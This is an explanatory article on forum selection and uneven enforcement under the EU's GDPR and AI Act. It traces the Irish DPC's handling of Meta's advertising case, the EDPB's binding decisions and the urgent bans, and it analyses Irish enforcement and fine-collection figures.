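# Regulatory arbitrage and uneven enforcement in decentralized AI oversight

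## How national enforcement of a common law allows arbitrage

A company that offers an online service in all 27 member states of the European Union must follow one data protection law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Each member state has its own data protection authority, an independent public body that can investigate and fine companies, and the location of the company's office largely decides which authority takes charge. Suppose a chatbot company from outside Europe opens its only EU office in Lisbon and runs its European service from there. The Portuguese authority then leads any investigation of that service, even if most of the users live in Germany and Poland. If the company had chosen Stockholm, the Swedish authority would lead instead, although the users, product and law would be the same.

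Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how a business operates so that a weaker rule or a weaker enforcer applies to it. When a company's choice of location decides which authority supervises it, the arbitrage is called forum selection, or, usually by critics, forum shopping. Forum selection can arise only under decentralized enforcement, where separate national authorities apply one common law, as they do with much EU technology law. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and several cases under it concern AI companies. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems and models, also relies heavily on national authorities.

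### Who does what under the GDPR

Each authority normally enforces the law in its own territory, so the Italian authority deals with a shop in Turin that mishandles its local customers' data. For cross-border cases, the GDPR uses a system called the one-stop-shop. A case is cross-border if a company handles data through offices in several member states, or if the work of a single office substantially affects people in more than one. The authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment then becomes the lead authority, which runs the case and is the company's "sole interlocutor".

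Other national authorities can take part as "concerned authorities" if the company also has an office in their country, if the processing substantially affects people living there, or if someone has complained to them. They see the lead authority's draft decision and may object to it. If they and the lead authority cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the matter. The EDPB consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The European Commission attends without a vote. The EDPB sends its binding decision to the national authorities, and the lead authority then issues the final decision to the company.

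The definition of main establishment therefore matters a great deal. For a company with offices in several member states, it is normally the place of its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides on the purposes and means of the data processing (why and how the company uses personal data) and has the power to carry those decisions out, that office is the main establishment instead. The EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor’s lead supervisory authority* (2023) illustrate this with a food retailer that makes all its decisions about marketing data in Rotterdam, so its lead authority is the Dutch one. A bank with headquarters in Frankfurt whose Vienna office makes all decisions about insurance data has two lead authorities, the Austrian authority for insurance and the authority of the German state of Hesse for banking.

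The company initially identifies its own main establishment, but other authorities may challenge its claim, and the company has to prove where it takes its decisions. According to the EDPB guidelines, the GDPR does not permit forum shopping. The EDPB has since become stricter about companies that take all their decisions outside Europe. Its 2023 guidelines advised such a company to designate an EU office with the authority to implement those decisions and enough assets to bear liability. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024), which the French authority requested, such a company has no main establishment and cannot use the one-stop-shop. The opinion does not address companies with a single EU office.

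The ban therefore applies only to companies that pretend to be based in a country, so a company that really moves its decision-makers to the country whose authority it prefers meets the legal test, whatever its reasons.

### The path of a case

A cross-border case goes through up to five steps.

1. **Complaint.** Someone complains, usually to the authority in their own country, which informs the lead authority. An authority can also open a case on its own initiative.
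2. **Lead investigation.** The lead authority decides what the inquiry will cover, gathers the facts and shares relevant information with the concerned authorities.
3. **Draft decision.** The lead authority sends the concerned authorities a draft that finds an infringement or does not, and proposes any fine or order.
4. **Objections.** The concerned authorities have four weeks to object. If none does, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, with two weeks for further objections.
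5. **Binding decision.** If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which decides by a two-thirds majority within one month, or two in complex cases. Failing that, a simple majority suffices in the following two weeks. The lead authority then has one month to adopt a final decision on that basis.

Few cases reach the EDPB. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 414 new cross-border cases in its register that year, 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, 572 final decisions and no binding decisions. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing, *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, this was the second consecutive year without a binding decision, although the number of procedures had risen from 982. The EDPB's *Cooperation between authorities* page now lists a binding decision from 2026, on a dispute that the Belgian authority submitted about the broadcaster VRT.

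The EDPB takes the two years without disputes as a sign of growing consensus. That may be right, but there would also be no disputes if concerned authorities had concluded that objecting was rarely worth the trouble, and there is some reason to suspect this. An objection counts only if it clearly demonstrates that the lead authority's draft poses significant risks to people's rights or, where relevant, to the free flow of data. *Deficient by Design?* (Gentile and Lynskey, 2022) argues that this burden, repeated in case after case, amounts in practice to a presumption in favor of the draft. It also argues that the lead authority's early choice of what to investigate can settle much of the outcome before anyone else has a formal say, which a count of disputes would not show.

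### Why the EU kept enforcement national

Gentile and Lynskey recount that under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which preceded the one-stop-shop, no strict rules coordinated the authorities in cross-border cases. Several authorities could claim the same case, and each applied its own standards. That system, too, encouraged forum shopping, and people's level of protection depended on where they lived. Lawmakers created the one-stop-shop so that a single decision would hold everywhere and companies would have one point of contact instead of 27.

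EU lawmakers also wanted to keep enforcement close to the people it protects. A Polish user can complain in Polish to the authority in Warsaw, and if the complaint fails, that authority issues the rejection, so the user can challenge it in a Polish court. Michal Bobek, then an Advocate General (an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice), wrote that the arrangement spares people from having to "tour" the Union's courtrooms. But if the lead authority upholds the complaint and orders only a weak remedy, the user may have to sue in the lead authority's country.

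National authorities also know their national law, which fills in much of the procedure that the GDPR leaves open, including the rights of complainants during an investigation and the conditions under which an organization may complain on someone's behalf. *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* (De Gregorio and Demková, 2025) argues more broadly that local enforcement can adapt to national circumstances in a way that central enforcement cannot. The GDPR also requires each authority to act with complete independence and take instructions from no one. Specialized bodies can meet this requirement more easily than the Commission, which is a political executive with its own industrial policy.

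These are good reasons, and they are probably decisive for a complaint that involves two neighboring countries. But the single point of contact, which is convenient for companies, is also the reason their choice of office matters.

### Two other ways to divide the work

Product-safety law has no lead authority of this kind. Each country has a market surveillance authority, which checks the products on its own market. If a dangerous toy is on sale in Madrid, the Spanish authority can act against it there, wherever in the EU the manufacturer has its headquarters. The AI Act builds on this model. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025), a student paper comparing the AI Act with the GDPR, describes the first as product-safety legislation and the second as a law of fundamental rights. It notes that national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the AI Act. Under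 a pure version of the model, a company gains little by moving its office from one member state to another, because jurisdiction depends on where the product is. The AI Act's actual procedure may or may not preserve that advantage, but De Gregorio and Demková warn that a patchwork of national practice could lead to regulatory arbitrage.

In the central model, the Commission enforces the law itself. It supervises the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into many AI systems. It also supervises some of those systems. The AI Act thus combines the product-safety model with the central one.

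Central supervision makes a company's location within the Union irrelevant. But if the central body is slow, short of staff or under political pressure, enforcement is weak across the whole Union, and no stricter authority can make up for it. De Gregorio and Demková raise the question of capacity and worry that the Commission's role may push national authorities aside.

Central escalation falls between national and central enforcement. It moves a case, or only the final decision on it, from a national authority to an EU-level body. Under an EDPB binding decision, for example, the national authority keeps the investigation but the EDPB decides the disputed points, as it did in the Irish authority's case over Meta's advertising.

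### What counts as arbitrage

Complaints about arbitrage in EU technology law tend to run together four kinds of event that call for different remedies.

Choosing a lenient authority is forum selection in the strict sense, because it changes who enforces the rules but not the rules themselves, the company's product or its users.

A company that withholds a chatbot from Europe may be avoiding the cost of the law or putting pressure on lawmakers, but this is not regulatory arbitrage, because the company no longer has a European business for a weaker enforcer to oversee. A company that closes its EU office but keeps serving Europeans puts itself in a worse legal position. The GDPR still covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. Without an establishment in the EU, the company loses the one-stop-shop and, according to the EDPB guidelines,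 must deal with the authorities in every member state where it is active.

A company can also restructure its business or redesign its product so that a rule no longer applies. The AI Act places many AI systems used in employment in its "high-risk" category, which carries heavier duties. A developer that removes the ranking function from its recruitment software to escape the category is engaging in regulatory arbitrage, but it is avoiding the rule itself, so if the redesign is lawful, moving the case to a different authority would change nothing.

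Finally, enforcement can be uneven without anyone exploiting the difference. According to EDPB figures for 2025, the Slovak authority issued 542 fines worth €468,953 in total, an average of less than €900 each. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, issued four, worth €530.8 million in total. Ireland and France together accounted for almost nine-tenths of the roughly €1.15 billion that all the authorities imposed.

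The totals in that table alone can't establish leniency or arbitrage, because they depend on which companies have offices where and on whether an authority tends to answer a minor breach with a small fine or a warning. A shopkeeper in Bratislava fined €900 did not choose the Slovak authority and cannot switch to another. Bobek similarly thought critics should establish under-enforcement with "facts and robust arguments". Gentile and Lynskey quote him and add that there is barely any reliable data for comparing authorities.

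Companies' motives are just as hard to establish. They settle in a country for its taxes, language or supply of engineers, and a lenient regulator may be an added benefit or may have played no part in the decision. It is easier to assess whether the rules make forum selection worthwhile.

### When forum selection pays

No statute sets a test for this. The four conditions below are a way to compare cases. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and forum selection loses most of its value if any one of them fails.

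Under the GDPR, a company can choose its supervisor by choosing where to put its European headquarters, provided it really makes its decisions there. This is much harder for some companies than for others. A manufacturer with its management and engineers in Lyon would have to move much of its business to get a different lead authority. A company arriving from California or Beijing has no European headquarters yet and can place its first one in any member state. Such newcomers have the most freedom to choose, and their services tend to reach every member state at once.

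A company gains little from a friendly supervisor if the other 26 national authorities can also investigate it. The GDPR only partly prevents this. Another authority may handle a case that concerns only an office in its country, or that substantially affects only people there, unless the lead authority decides to take it. In exceptional circumstances, it may also impose urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. Otherwise, it can object to the lead authority's draft decision, but only once there is a draft.

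A company's choice of office can have regulatory value because national authorities enforce the common law differently in practice. The law leaves plenty of room for this, since each member state funds its own authority and appoints its leadership, and each authority has its own procedures and priorities. Differences in speed matter as much as differences in severity, because a company may benefit greatly from an authority that imposes large fines many years late.

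**No higher body corrects the result quickly.** Once a draft exists, the GDPR's deadlines are short, adding up to about four and a half months: four weeks for objections, at most two and a half months for the EDPB, and one month for the final decision. This total excludes the time the lead authority spends weighing the objections. The investigation before the draft has no fixed deadline, because the GDPR requires only that the lead authority submit its draft "without delay". The EU has since adopted a separate regulation on procedure, which the authorities spent part of 2025 preparing to apply. If a lead authority fails to act, any other authority may ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, due within two weeks, but it must show an urgent need to protect people's rights.

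## Meta's advertising case and the overruling of the lead authority

A dispute over advertising on Facebook and Instagram went through every stage of that procedure. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the privacy organization noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, lodged complaints on behalf of two users, one about Facebook with the Austrian authority and one about Instagram with the Belgian authority. The timeline in the EDPB's *Binding Decision 4/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023) confirms the May date for Instagram, though some later accounts put the filing in January 2019. ("SA" stands for supervisory authority, the GDPR's term for a data protection authority.) Meta, then called Facebook, ran both services in Europe through an Irish company, so the DPC was the lead authority, and the Belgian authority forwarded its complaint to Dublin within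 six days.

The complaints were about the legal basis for targeted advertising. A company may use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases, and Meta has relied on three of them at different times. A company can get the person's consent, which must be freely given and which the person can withdraw. It can use data it needs to perform a contract with the person, as a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. It can also rely on its legitimate interests, unless the person's interests outweigh them.

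According to the Austrian authority, Meta switched the legal basis for its advertising from consent to contract on 25 May 2018. Instagram users had to accept the new terms or delete their accounts. In noyb's view, this was "forced consent" relabeled as a contract. If Meta's contract argument was right, the company did not have to offer users any choice about targeted advertising.

### The Irish draft

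The DPC opened its inquiry into Instagram on 20 August 2018 and then corresponded for months with noyb and Meta about what the inquiry should cover. It issued a draft inquiry report in May 2020, took comments from both sides, and finished the report in January 2021. It sent the parties a preliminary draft decision eleven months later.

Article 60 of the GDPR required the DPC to send the concerned authorities a draft "without delay". The DPC sent its Instagram draft on 1 April 2022. Its Facebook draft is dated 6 October 2021.

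The DPC accepted Meta's main argument. It reasoned that Instagram's terms describe a "personalised" service, that any reasonable user would understand advertising to be part of the bargain, and that Meta could therefore rely on the contract in principle. EDPB guidelines from 2019 took the opposite view as a general rule, but the DPC treated them as helpful rather than conclusive. It also thought a data protection authority should not decide what is essential to a contract.

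In its draft, the DPC still found that Meta had told users too little for them to work out which data it used, for what purpose and on which legal basis. For this it proposed fines of €18 million to €23 million over Instagram and €28 million to €36 million over Facebook. The second range often appears as the proposal for the whole case, but it covers Facebook alone. The Irish Times (2023) gave the combined maximum as €59 million.

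The DPC's position can be read as a sign that it was too close to the company or as a judgment on an unsettled legal question. The complainant took the first view, and noyb (2021) reported that Facebook had cited ten meetings with the DPC in its submissions on the contract argument. Regulators routinely meet the companies they supervise, however, so the meetings do not by themselves show that the DPC was too close. The legal question was also still open. A German court had asked the Court of Justice about Meta's legal bases in April 2021, and the answer was more than a year away when the DPC sent out the Instagram draft.

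### What counted as an objection

Ten national authorities, counting Germany's several as one, objected to the Instagram draft on 28 and 29 April 2022, just within the four-week limit. Nine of them disputed the contract finding. Some argued that Meta owes targeted advertising to advertisers, who pay for it, and not to users. The German and Dutch authorities doubted that users had knowingly entered into a contract at all, since the DPC itself had found that Meta was not transparent with them.

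Five authorities called the fine too low. The German authorities calculated that it was about 0.03% of the Meta group's annual turnover. The Dutch authority put Meta's revenue at about $235 million a day and said the company would earn the fine back in a few hours. The French and Italian authorities cited Luxembourg, Amazon's lead authority, which had fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 after a complaint about the legal basis for its advertising. That fine was 32 times the highest amount the DPC proposed for Instagram.

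In July 2022 the DPC replied that it would not follow any of the objections, because it did not consider them "relevant" or "reasoned". An objection is relevant if it concerns whether the company broke the law or whether the planned action against it is lawful, and reasoned if it shows significant risks. Under Article 65 the DPC had to refer the dispute to the EDPB, which applies the same test itself and takes no position on the substance of objections that fail it.

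The EDPB admitted most of the Instagram objections, including all nine against the contract finding. It rejected several requests for specific measures as inadmissible, without examining their merits. These included requests from the German and Norwegian authorities that Meta erase the data it had used unlawfully, and from the German authorities for a ban on the advertising until Meta had a valid basis for it. An Italian objection about excessive use of data also failed. The EDPB upheld another Italian objection, that Meta had treated users unfairly, and so added an infringement that the DPC had not considered.

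### The binding decisions and the fines

Meta asked the EDPB to wait for the Court of Justice. The EDPB declined, citing among other things the complainants' right to a decision within a reasonable time, and adopted its Instagram decision on 5 December 2022 together with a parallel one on Facebook. It told the DPC to make five main changes in the Instagram case:

- find that Meta had no valid legal basis for its advertising;
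- find that Meta had also breached the principle of fairness;
- order Meta to bring the advertising into line with the law within three months;
- set a "significantly higher" fine for the lack of transparency and add one for the missing legal basis;
- delete the finding that Meta did not need consent, and investigate further.

The EDPB left the amounts of the fines to the DPC. According to the CNIL (2023), the French authority, the DPC adopted its decisions on 31 December and fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram. The total of €390 million was more than six times the maximum the DPC had proposed, but less than two days of Meta's revenue, based on the Dutch authority's figures.

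In its final Facebook decision, the DPC (2023) recorded that it had made the new findings because the EDPB required them. Facebook wanted the three-month compliance period to start later, arguing that an immediate start would prejudice its right to appeal. The DPC was unsympathetic and replied that the EDPB had clearly called for urgent action and that Facebook had the resources to comply.

The dates in the Instagram case make it possible to work out how long each stage took.

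| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian authority forwards the complaint | 25 to 31 May 2018 | 6 |
| DPC opens an inquiry | 31 May to 20 August 2018 | 81 |
| DPC investigates and writes its draft | 20 August 2018 to 1 April 2022 | 1,320 |
| Concerned authorities object | 1 to 29 April 2022 | 28 |
| DPC answers the objections and refers the dispute | 29 April to 11 August 2022 | 104 |
| EDPB completes the file | 11 August to 5 October 2022 | 55 |
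| EDPB decides | 5 October to 5 December 2022 | 61 |
| DPC adopts the final decision | 5 to 31 December 2022 | 26 |
| **Total** | | **1,681** |

The case took four years and seven months, and 84% of that time passed before any other authority saw a draft. The stages with fixed deadlines (objections, the EDPB's decision and the final decision) took 115 days. Answering objections and completing the file, for which the GDPR sets no deadline, took another 159 days. The draft in the Facebook case came six months sooner, but the final decision came on the same day.

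By comparison, the CNIL took 241 days to decide a third noyb complaint from 25 May 2018, about Google's Android system, and fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019. It could act alone because it found that Google did not yet have a main establishment in the EU, so the one-stop-shop did not apply. The CNIL may have had an easier question, since Google claimed to have users' consent and the CNIL had to judge whether that consent was valid. The CNIL also had no draft to circulate and no objections to answer, but those steps took only nine months of the Instagram case, so most of the difference in time came from the investigation.

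### Who decides what to investigate

In its complaint, noyb had asked for a full investigation of Meta's processing, including the purpose and legal basis of each operation. The DPC, which set the scope of the inquiry as lead authority, looked mainly at Instagram's terms and data policy as they stood when noyb complained and excluded later versions. One result was that the DPC gave little weight to how long the infringement had lasted when it set the fine.

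The concerned authorities could not correct these limits themselves. In September 2022 the EDPB's secretariat asked the DPC for about twenty documents on the scope and conduct of the inquiry, including the draft and final inquiry reports. The DPC declined. It argued that the file was already sufficient, and it worried that the EDPB might rely on material that the DPC had never put to Meta as part of an allegation. The second concern is serious, since a company must be able to answer the evidence against it. But the refusal meant that the EDPB reviewed the inquiry mainly through the DPC's own account of it.

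Several authorities suspected that Meta was also using sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political views, for which the GDPR sets stricter conditions. The EDPB lacked the facts to settle this because the DPC had not investigated it. The EDPB therefore ordered the DPC to open a new investigation into sensitive data on Instagram and then submit a new draft decision.

The DPC sued the EDPB over that order in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and also challenged similar orders in the Facebook decision and in a third decision, about WhatsApp. It argued that the EDPB may settle disputes about a draft but may not direct an independent authority to investigate something new.

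On 29 January 2025 the General Court dismissed the DPC's actions. It held that an objection may concern gaps in the lead authority's analysis, and that the EDPB must decide every matter that a relevant and reasoned objection raises. If the facts are insufficient for a decision, the EDPB may require the lead authority to gather more. In the Court's view, the independence of national authorities protects them from outside pressure but does not release them from the duty to cooperate with each other.

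The ruling weakens the lead authority's strongest advantage, since concerned authorities can now contest what a draft decision leaves out. But they must wait for the draft, and the same lead authority conducts the new investigation. Almost 26 months passed between the EDPB's order and the judgment upholding it.

The law did not require the DPC to keep its inquiry narrow either. In 2026 Meta challenged a different DPC draft decision in the Irish High Court, arguing that the DPC had exceeded its powers. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* reports that Ms Justice Siobhán Phelan rejected the argument. She found nothing in the GDPR's complaint provision or in Irish law to stop a single user's complaint from raising systemic issues, provided the user was personally affected. On that reasoning, the DPC had considerable freedom to widen its inquiry in 2018.

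### Norway's urgent ban

After the fines, Meta kept running targeted advertising in Europe, but when the three months ran out in April 2023, it changed the legal basis for most of it from contract to legitimate interests. The DPC began to assess whether this complied with its order. On 4 July, the Court of Justice answered the German court. It held that a company can rely on a contract only if the processing is objectively indispensable to it, and that Meta could not use legitimate interests to personalize advertising without users' consent. The ruling confirmed the EDPB's position on the main legal question and contradicted the Irish draft.

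Ten days later the Norwegian authority stopped waiting for the Irish authority and used Article 66, the GDPR's urgent procedure, to ban Meta from targeting advertising at people in Norway on either the contract or the legitimate-interests basis. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). The ban ran for the maximum of three months from 4 August, and the authority backed it with a penalty of one million kroner (just under €90,000) a day. Meta asked the Oslo District Court to suspend the ban and lost.

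A three-month ban in one country was only a nuisance for Meta. But Article 66 also allowed the Norwegian authority to ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, and it did so in late September. On 27 October 2023 the EDPB ordered the DPC to ban the advertising on both legal bases throughout the EEA within two weeks. The DPC adopted the ban on 10 November. By then Meta had announced that users could either consent to targeted advertising or pay for a subscription without it, which started a new dispute about whether such consent is freely given.

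The urgent route took less than four months to get from Norway's ban to one covering 30 countries, while the ordinary route took more than four and a half years to reach a fine. This comparison makes Article 66 look better than it is, because Norway could build on the DPC's completed inquiry, two binding decisions and a recent judgment of the Court of Justice. An authority using Article 66 at the start of a case would have had to prove both the infringement and the urgency with little earlier work to rely on. Still, the procedure worked well as a remedy for a lead authority that is slow to *enforce* a decision.

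### WhatsApp and the right to challenge the EDPB

An earlier case about WhatsApp, another Meta service, had followed a similar course. In December 2018 the DPC opened an inquiry, on its own initiative, into whether WhatsApp told people enough about how it used their data. Foo Yun Chee of Reuters reported that the DPC sent the other authorities a draft on Christmas Eve 2020, proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. The authorities could not agree on the draft.

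In July 2021 the EDPB required a higher fine and further findings of infringement. *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions* (Pingen, 2026), a summary of the later litigation, lists "lossy hashing" among the disputed points. WhatsApp used it to turn the phone numbers of non-users into shortened codes. The EDPB told the DPC to treat these codes as personal data, which brought them within the GDPR. On 20 August 2021 the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million, four and a half times the top of its draft range. The investigation had again taken most of the time, at about two years, compared with eight months for everything after the draft.

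WhatsApp then challenged the DPC's final decision in the Irish courts and the EDPB's binding decision in the General Court. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the challenge to the binding decision. It reasoned that the binding decision was an intermediate step, so WhatsApp could challenge only the final decision, and only in a national court.

On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice (CJEU) set that order aside in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). According to its press release, the Court gave two reasons. First, the EU courts could review the binding decision because it came from an EU body, fixed that body's final position and bound the national authorities. Second, the decision concerned WhatsApp directly, because the DPC had no discretion to depart from the EDPB's findings. WhatsApp's parallel case in Ireland made no difference. The Court did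 not rule on whether WhatsApp had broken the law, and sent the case back to the General Court to decide that.

The judgment follows from how the Meta cases worked. The DPC signed the final decisions, but the EDPB had decided the contested points, so a company that could sue only the DPC would have been suing a body that was carrying out the EDPB's decisions. The judgment also prolongs disputes, because companies can now contest the same fine in two court systems. Four and a half years after the EDPB's decision on WhatsApp, the EU courts had settled only that the company was allowed to sue. Complainants are in a weaker position than companies before the EDPB. In the Instagram case, the EDPB held that its decision was unlikely to affect the complainant adversely, so the complainant had no right to a hearing there.

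### Corrected, but late

The legal outcome is a strong argument for escalation. The Irish DPC, as lead authority, had accepted an argument that would have allowed Meta to target advertising at users throughout Europe without asking for their consent. Other authorities objected, the EDPB overruled the DPC's draft decision, the fines rose sharply, and the Court of Justice later confirmed the EDPB's view of the contract basis. Without Article 65, the draft could have become the final decision for every country concerned. The DPC did not obstruct the outcome after it was overruled. It met its one-month deadline, held Meta to the three-month deadline, and imposed the ban in November 2023.

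The case against the EDPB's intervention is that it came late and had limited reach. Meta used the contract basis for almost five years, and the EDPB did not order it to erase the data. The EDPB also lacked the information to estimate how much Meta had earned from the infringement, so it asked the DPC to find out whether an estimate was possible. The fine of two days' revenue was probably less than the gain, although nobody has published a figure that would prove it. The DPC had left out the question of sensitive data, which was still in litigation two years later.

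Both accounts are accurate, but the second matters more for forum selection. Escalation meant that Meta gained no lasting benefit from the DPC's lenient reading of the law, but it could not recover the years the inquiry had taken. A company choosing where to put its European office would care about that delay. Meta is poor evidence of such a calculation, since it chose Dublin for its international headquarters in 2008, a decade before the one-stop-shop existed, and may have benefited from the Irish authority's pace by luck.

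## Ireland's record as lead authority

The Meta inquiry is a single slow case, which is weak evidence of how an authority usually works. Critics charge more broadly that Ireland is the weak point of the whole system. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. People still quote that figure, but it is five years old. The latest full-year figures come from the DPC's annual report for 2025, and the DPC compiled them using its own definitions.

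| Measure | Figure | What the DPC includes |
|---|---|---|
| New cases, 2025 | 16,160 | Every contact that needs follow-up, including requests for advice |
| New complaints, 2025 | 3,385 | Cases that went on to the complaint-handling process |
| Complaints concluded, 2025 | 2,569 | 1,691 of them dated from earlier years |
| Cross-border complaints as lead authority, 2025 | 315 received, 208 concluded | Settlements and dismissals as well as decisions |
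| The same, since May 2018 | 1,927 received, 1,519 concluded | As above |
| Open inquiries, end of 2025 | 87, of which 53 cross-border | Formal investigations under Irish law |
| Final decisions, 2025 | 10, of which 7 cross-border | Decisions that found no infringement as well |
| Fines imposed | €530.8 million in 2025, €4.04 billion since May 2018 | The amount in the decision, before any appeal |
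| Fines collected, 2025 | €125,000 | One fine, after a court confirmed it |
| Budget and staff, 2025 | €29.1 million, 295 people | State funding for the year, staff at year end |

Newspapers tend to report the number of new cases as complaints, as in the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026), but only about a fifth of those cases became what the DPC counts as complaints. New cases still rose by 45% in a year, partly because people now use AI tools to write their submissions, and 2026 was on course for more than 20,000. The DPC concluded more complaints than in 2024 but still fell behind, by 816 complaints overall and by 107 cross-border ones.

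Since 2018 the DPC has concluded 79% of the cross-border complaints it leads. This does not refute the 2021 figure, which covered only major cases, and "concluded" includes complaints settled without a formal decision. Of the 208 cross-border complaints that the DPC concluded in 2025, 163 ended in an amicable resolution between the company and the complainant. Six ended in a formal decision, of which four brought a reprimand, two found no infringement, and none imposed a fine. In one of the six, about Microsoft, another authority formally objected to the DPC's draft, and the DPC revised it until all the authorities accepted it. This case gives some support to the EDPB's view that authorities now settle their differences without a binding decision.

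Max Schrems of noyb makes a much harsher claim, that the DPC dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. Zenner and Koomen (2026) repeat it in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, which proposes a European enforcement agency. Dividing the DPC's ten final decisions in 2025 by the 11,734 cases it concluded that year gives a similar result, with 99.91% ending without a final decision. But those cases include requests for advice, and a complainant who receives her data after the DPC steps in gets what she wanted without a decision. The DPC formally rejected or dismissed 53 cases in 2025.

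Most of these complaints are about one person's data or one closed account. Forum selection matters more in large inquiries, which can force a company to change its business, but the DPC has concluded fewer of these. It concluded four in 2025, three into Irish public bodies and one cross-border inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China. That year it also opened two large cross-border inquiries, another into TikTok and one into X's training of its Grok AI models. At seven cross-border decisions a year, the 53 open inquiries would take more than seven years to clear. The rate may improve, since the DPC also issued 88 provisional decisions in cross-border cases in 2025.

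### Slow with hospitals too

Two decisions from autumn 2026 illustrate how long a large inquiry can take. In September the DPC fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data between May 2018 and February 2020. *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* (Duball) dates the case to 2020, and The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) traces it to complaints from as early as 2018. Three weeks before the fine, Zenner and Koomen wrote that the DPC had never completed an inquiry into Google. In November the DPC fined the company behind the dating app Tinder €11 million, six years and ten months after opening the inquiry (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

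The DPC has been just as slow in cases that involve no multinational and no foreign authority. In October 2019 it opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It finished its reports in March 2021, but the Health Service Executive, which runs the hospital, did not receive a draft decision until December 2025. The DPC issued its final decision, with a €300,000 fine, in June 2026. An education board in Dublin reported a breach of students' data in November 2018 and received a decision in June 2025.

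The DPC left a hospital case without a draft for more than four years, a delay that would not help American companies. The domestic cases suggest a shortage of staff or poor organization, and weaken the idea that the DPC delays as a favor to technology companies. The reason for the delay makes little difference, however, to a company choosing where to put its office. Newer domestic inquiries have moved faster. One into a children's hospital service, opened in August 2025, produced a decision in under fourteen months.

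### Fines imposed and fines paid

The total of DPC fines is often given as €4.5 billion. IAPP (2025), the news service of a professional association for privacy specialists, used that figure in November 2025, but the DPC's own count was €4.04 billion at the end of that year. The total reached roughly €4.5 billion only with the Google fine in September 2026. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) then put the total at about that figure and the amount paid at barely €20 million.

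Noyb puts the share of DPC fines collected at 0.6%. This matches the DPC's own count for 2020 to October 2024, reported in The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines* (2024). By the end of 2025 the share had fallen to about 0.5%, because fines had grown while payments had barely increased. Foxe obtained the yearly amounts through a freedom-of-information request for *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines* (2026).

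| Year of the fine | Imposed | Collected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | €530.8 million | €125,000 |

Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and if the company appeals, the DPC cannot collect it until the court has heard the appeal. The one fine collected in 2025 came from the Dublin education board, which accepted the findings and did not oppose the DPC in court. A court confirmed that fine six months after the decision. Large companies usually appeal, so the collection rate mostly measures how long Irish appeals last. The DPC told Foxe that it considers none of the fines uncollectable.

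The appeals have moved slowly. LinkedIn challenged a €310 million fine in November 2024. A year later, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect, the High Court spent three days on preliminary questions, including whether a company may bring new evidence and how closely the court should review the DPC's decision. Meta persuaded the High Court to pause one of its appeals until the EU courts had ruled on WhatsApp's case. The DPC opposed this, and the Court of Appeal set the High Court's order aside in May 2025.

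An appeal can also suspend the orders that come with a fine, which may matter more to a company than the fine itself. In April 2025 the DPC ordered TikTok to stop sending European users' data to China unless it complied with the law within six months. TikTok argued that this would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025 the High Court suspended the orders until it could hear TikTok's appeal, on condition that TikTok told users more about the transfers. The DPC appealed against the suspension, and in December the Supreme Court agreed to hear that appeal directly.

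The DPC has imposed more in fines than any other authority, but a large part of its total exists because other authorities objected. TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025* credits Ireland with both the highest total and the largest single fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023. The DPC's draft in that case contained no fine, and the EDPB required one. That fine and the increases in the WhatsApp and Meta advertising cases, measured from the top of the DPC's proposed ranges, add up to about €1.7 billion, or two-fifths of everything the DPC had imposed by the end of 2025. The DPC's later record is better, as the other authorities accepted its €530 million TikTok fine without a dispute.

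### Why counting fines does not measure strictness

Ireland issued four fines in 2025, which makes it look like one of the most lenient countries in Europe by number of fines. McCann FitzGerald, summarizing the EDPB's figures, counts 499 in Germany and 324 in Spain. In 2024, according to Zenner and Koomen, Germany issued 416 fines, Spain 281 and Italy 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. By value, Ireland looks like the strictest, with an average of about €133 million per fine against €96,000 in Germany and €139,000 in Spain. Almost all of the Irish total came from the fine against TikTok, the only company the DPC fined that year. The other three fines, all against public bodies, totaled €773,000.

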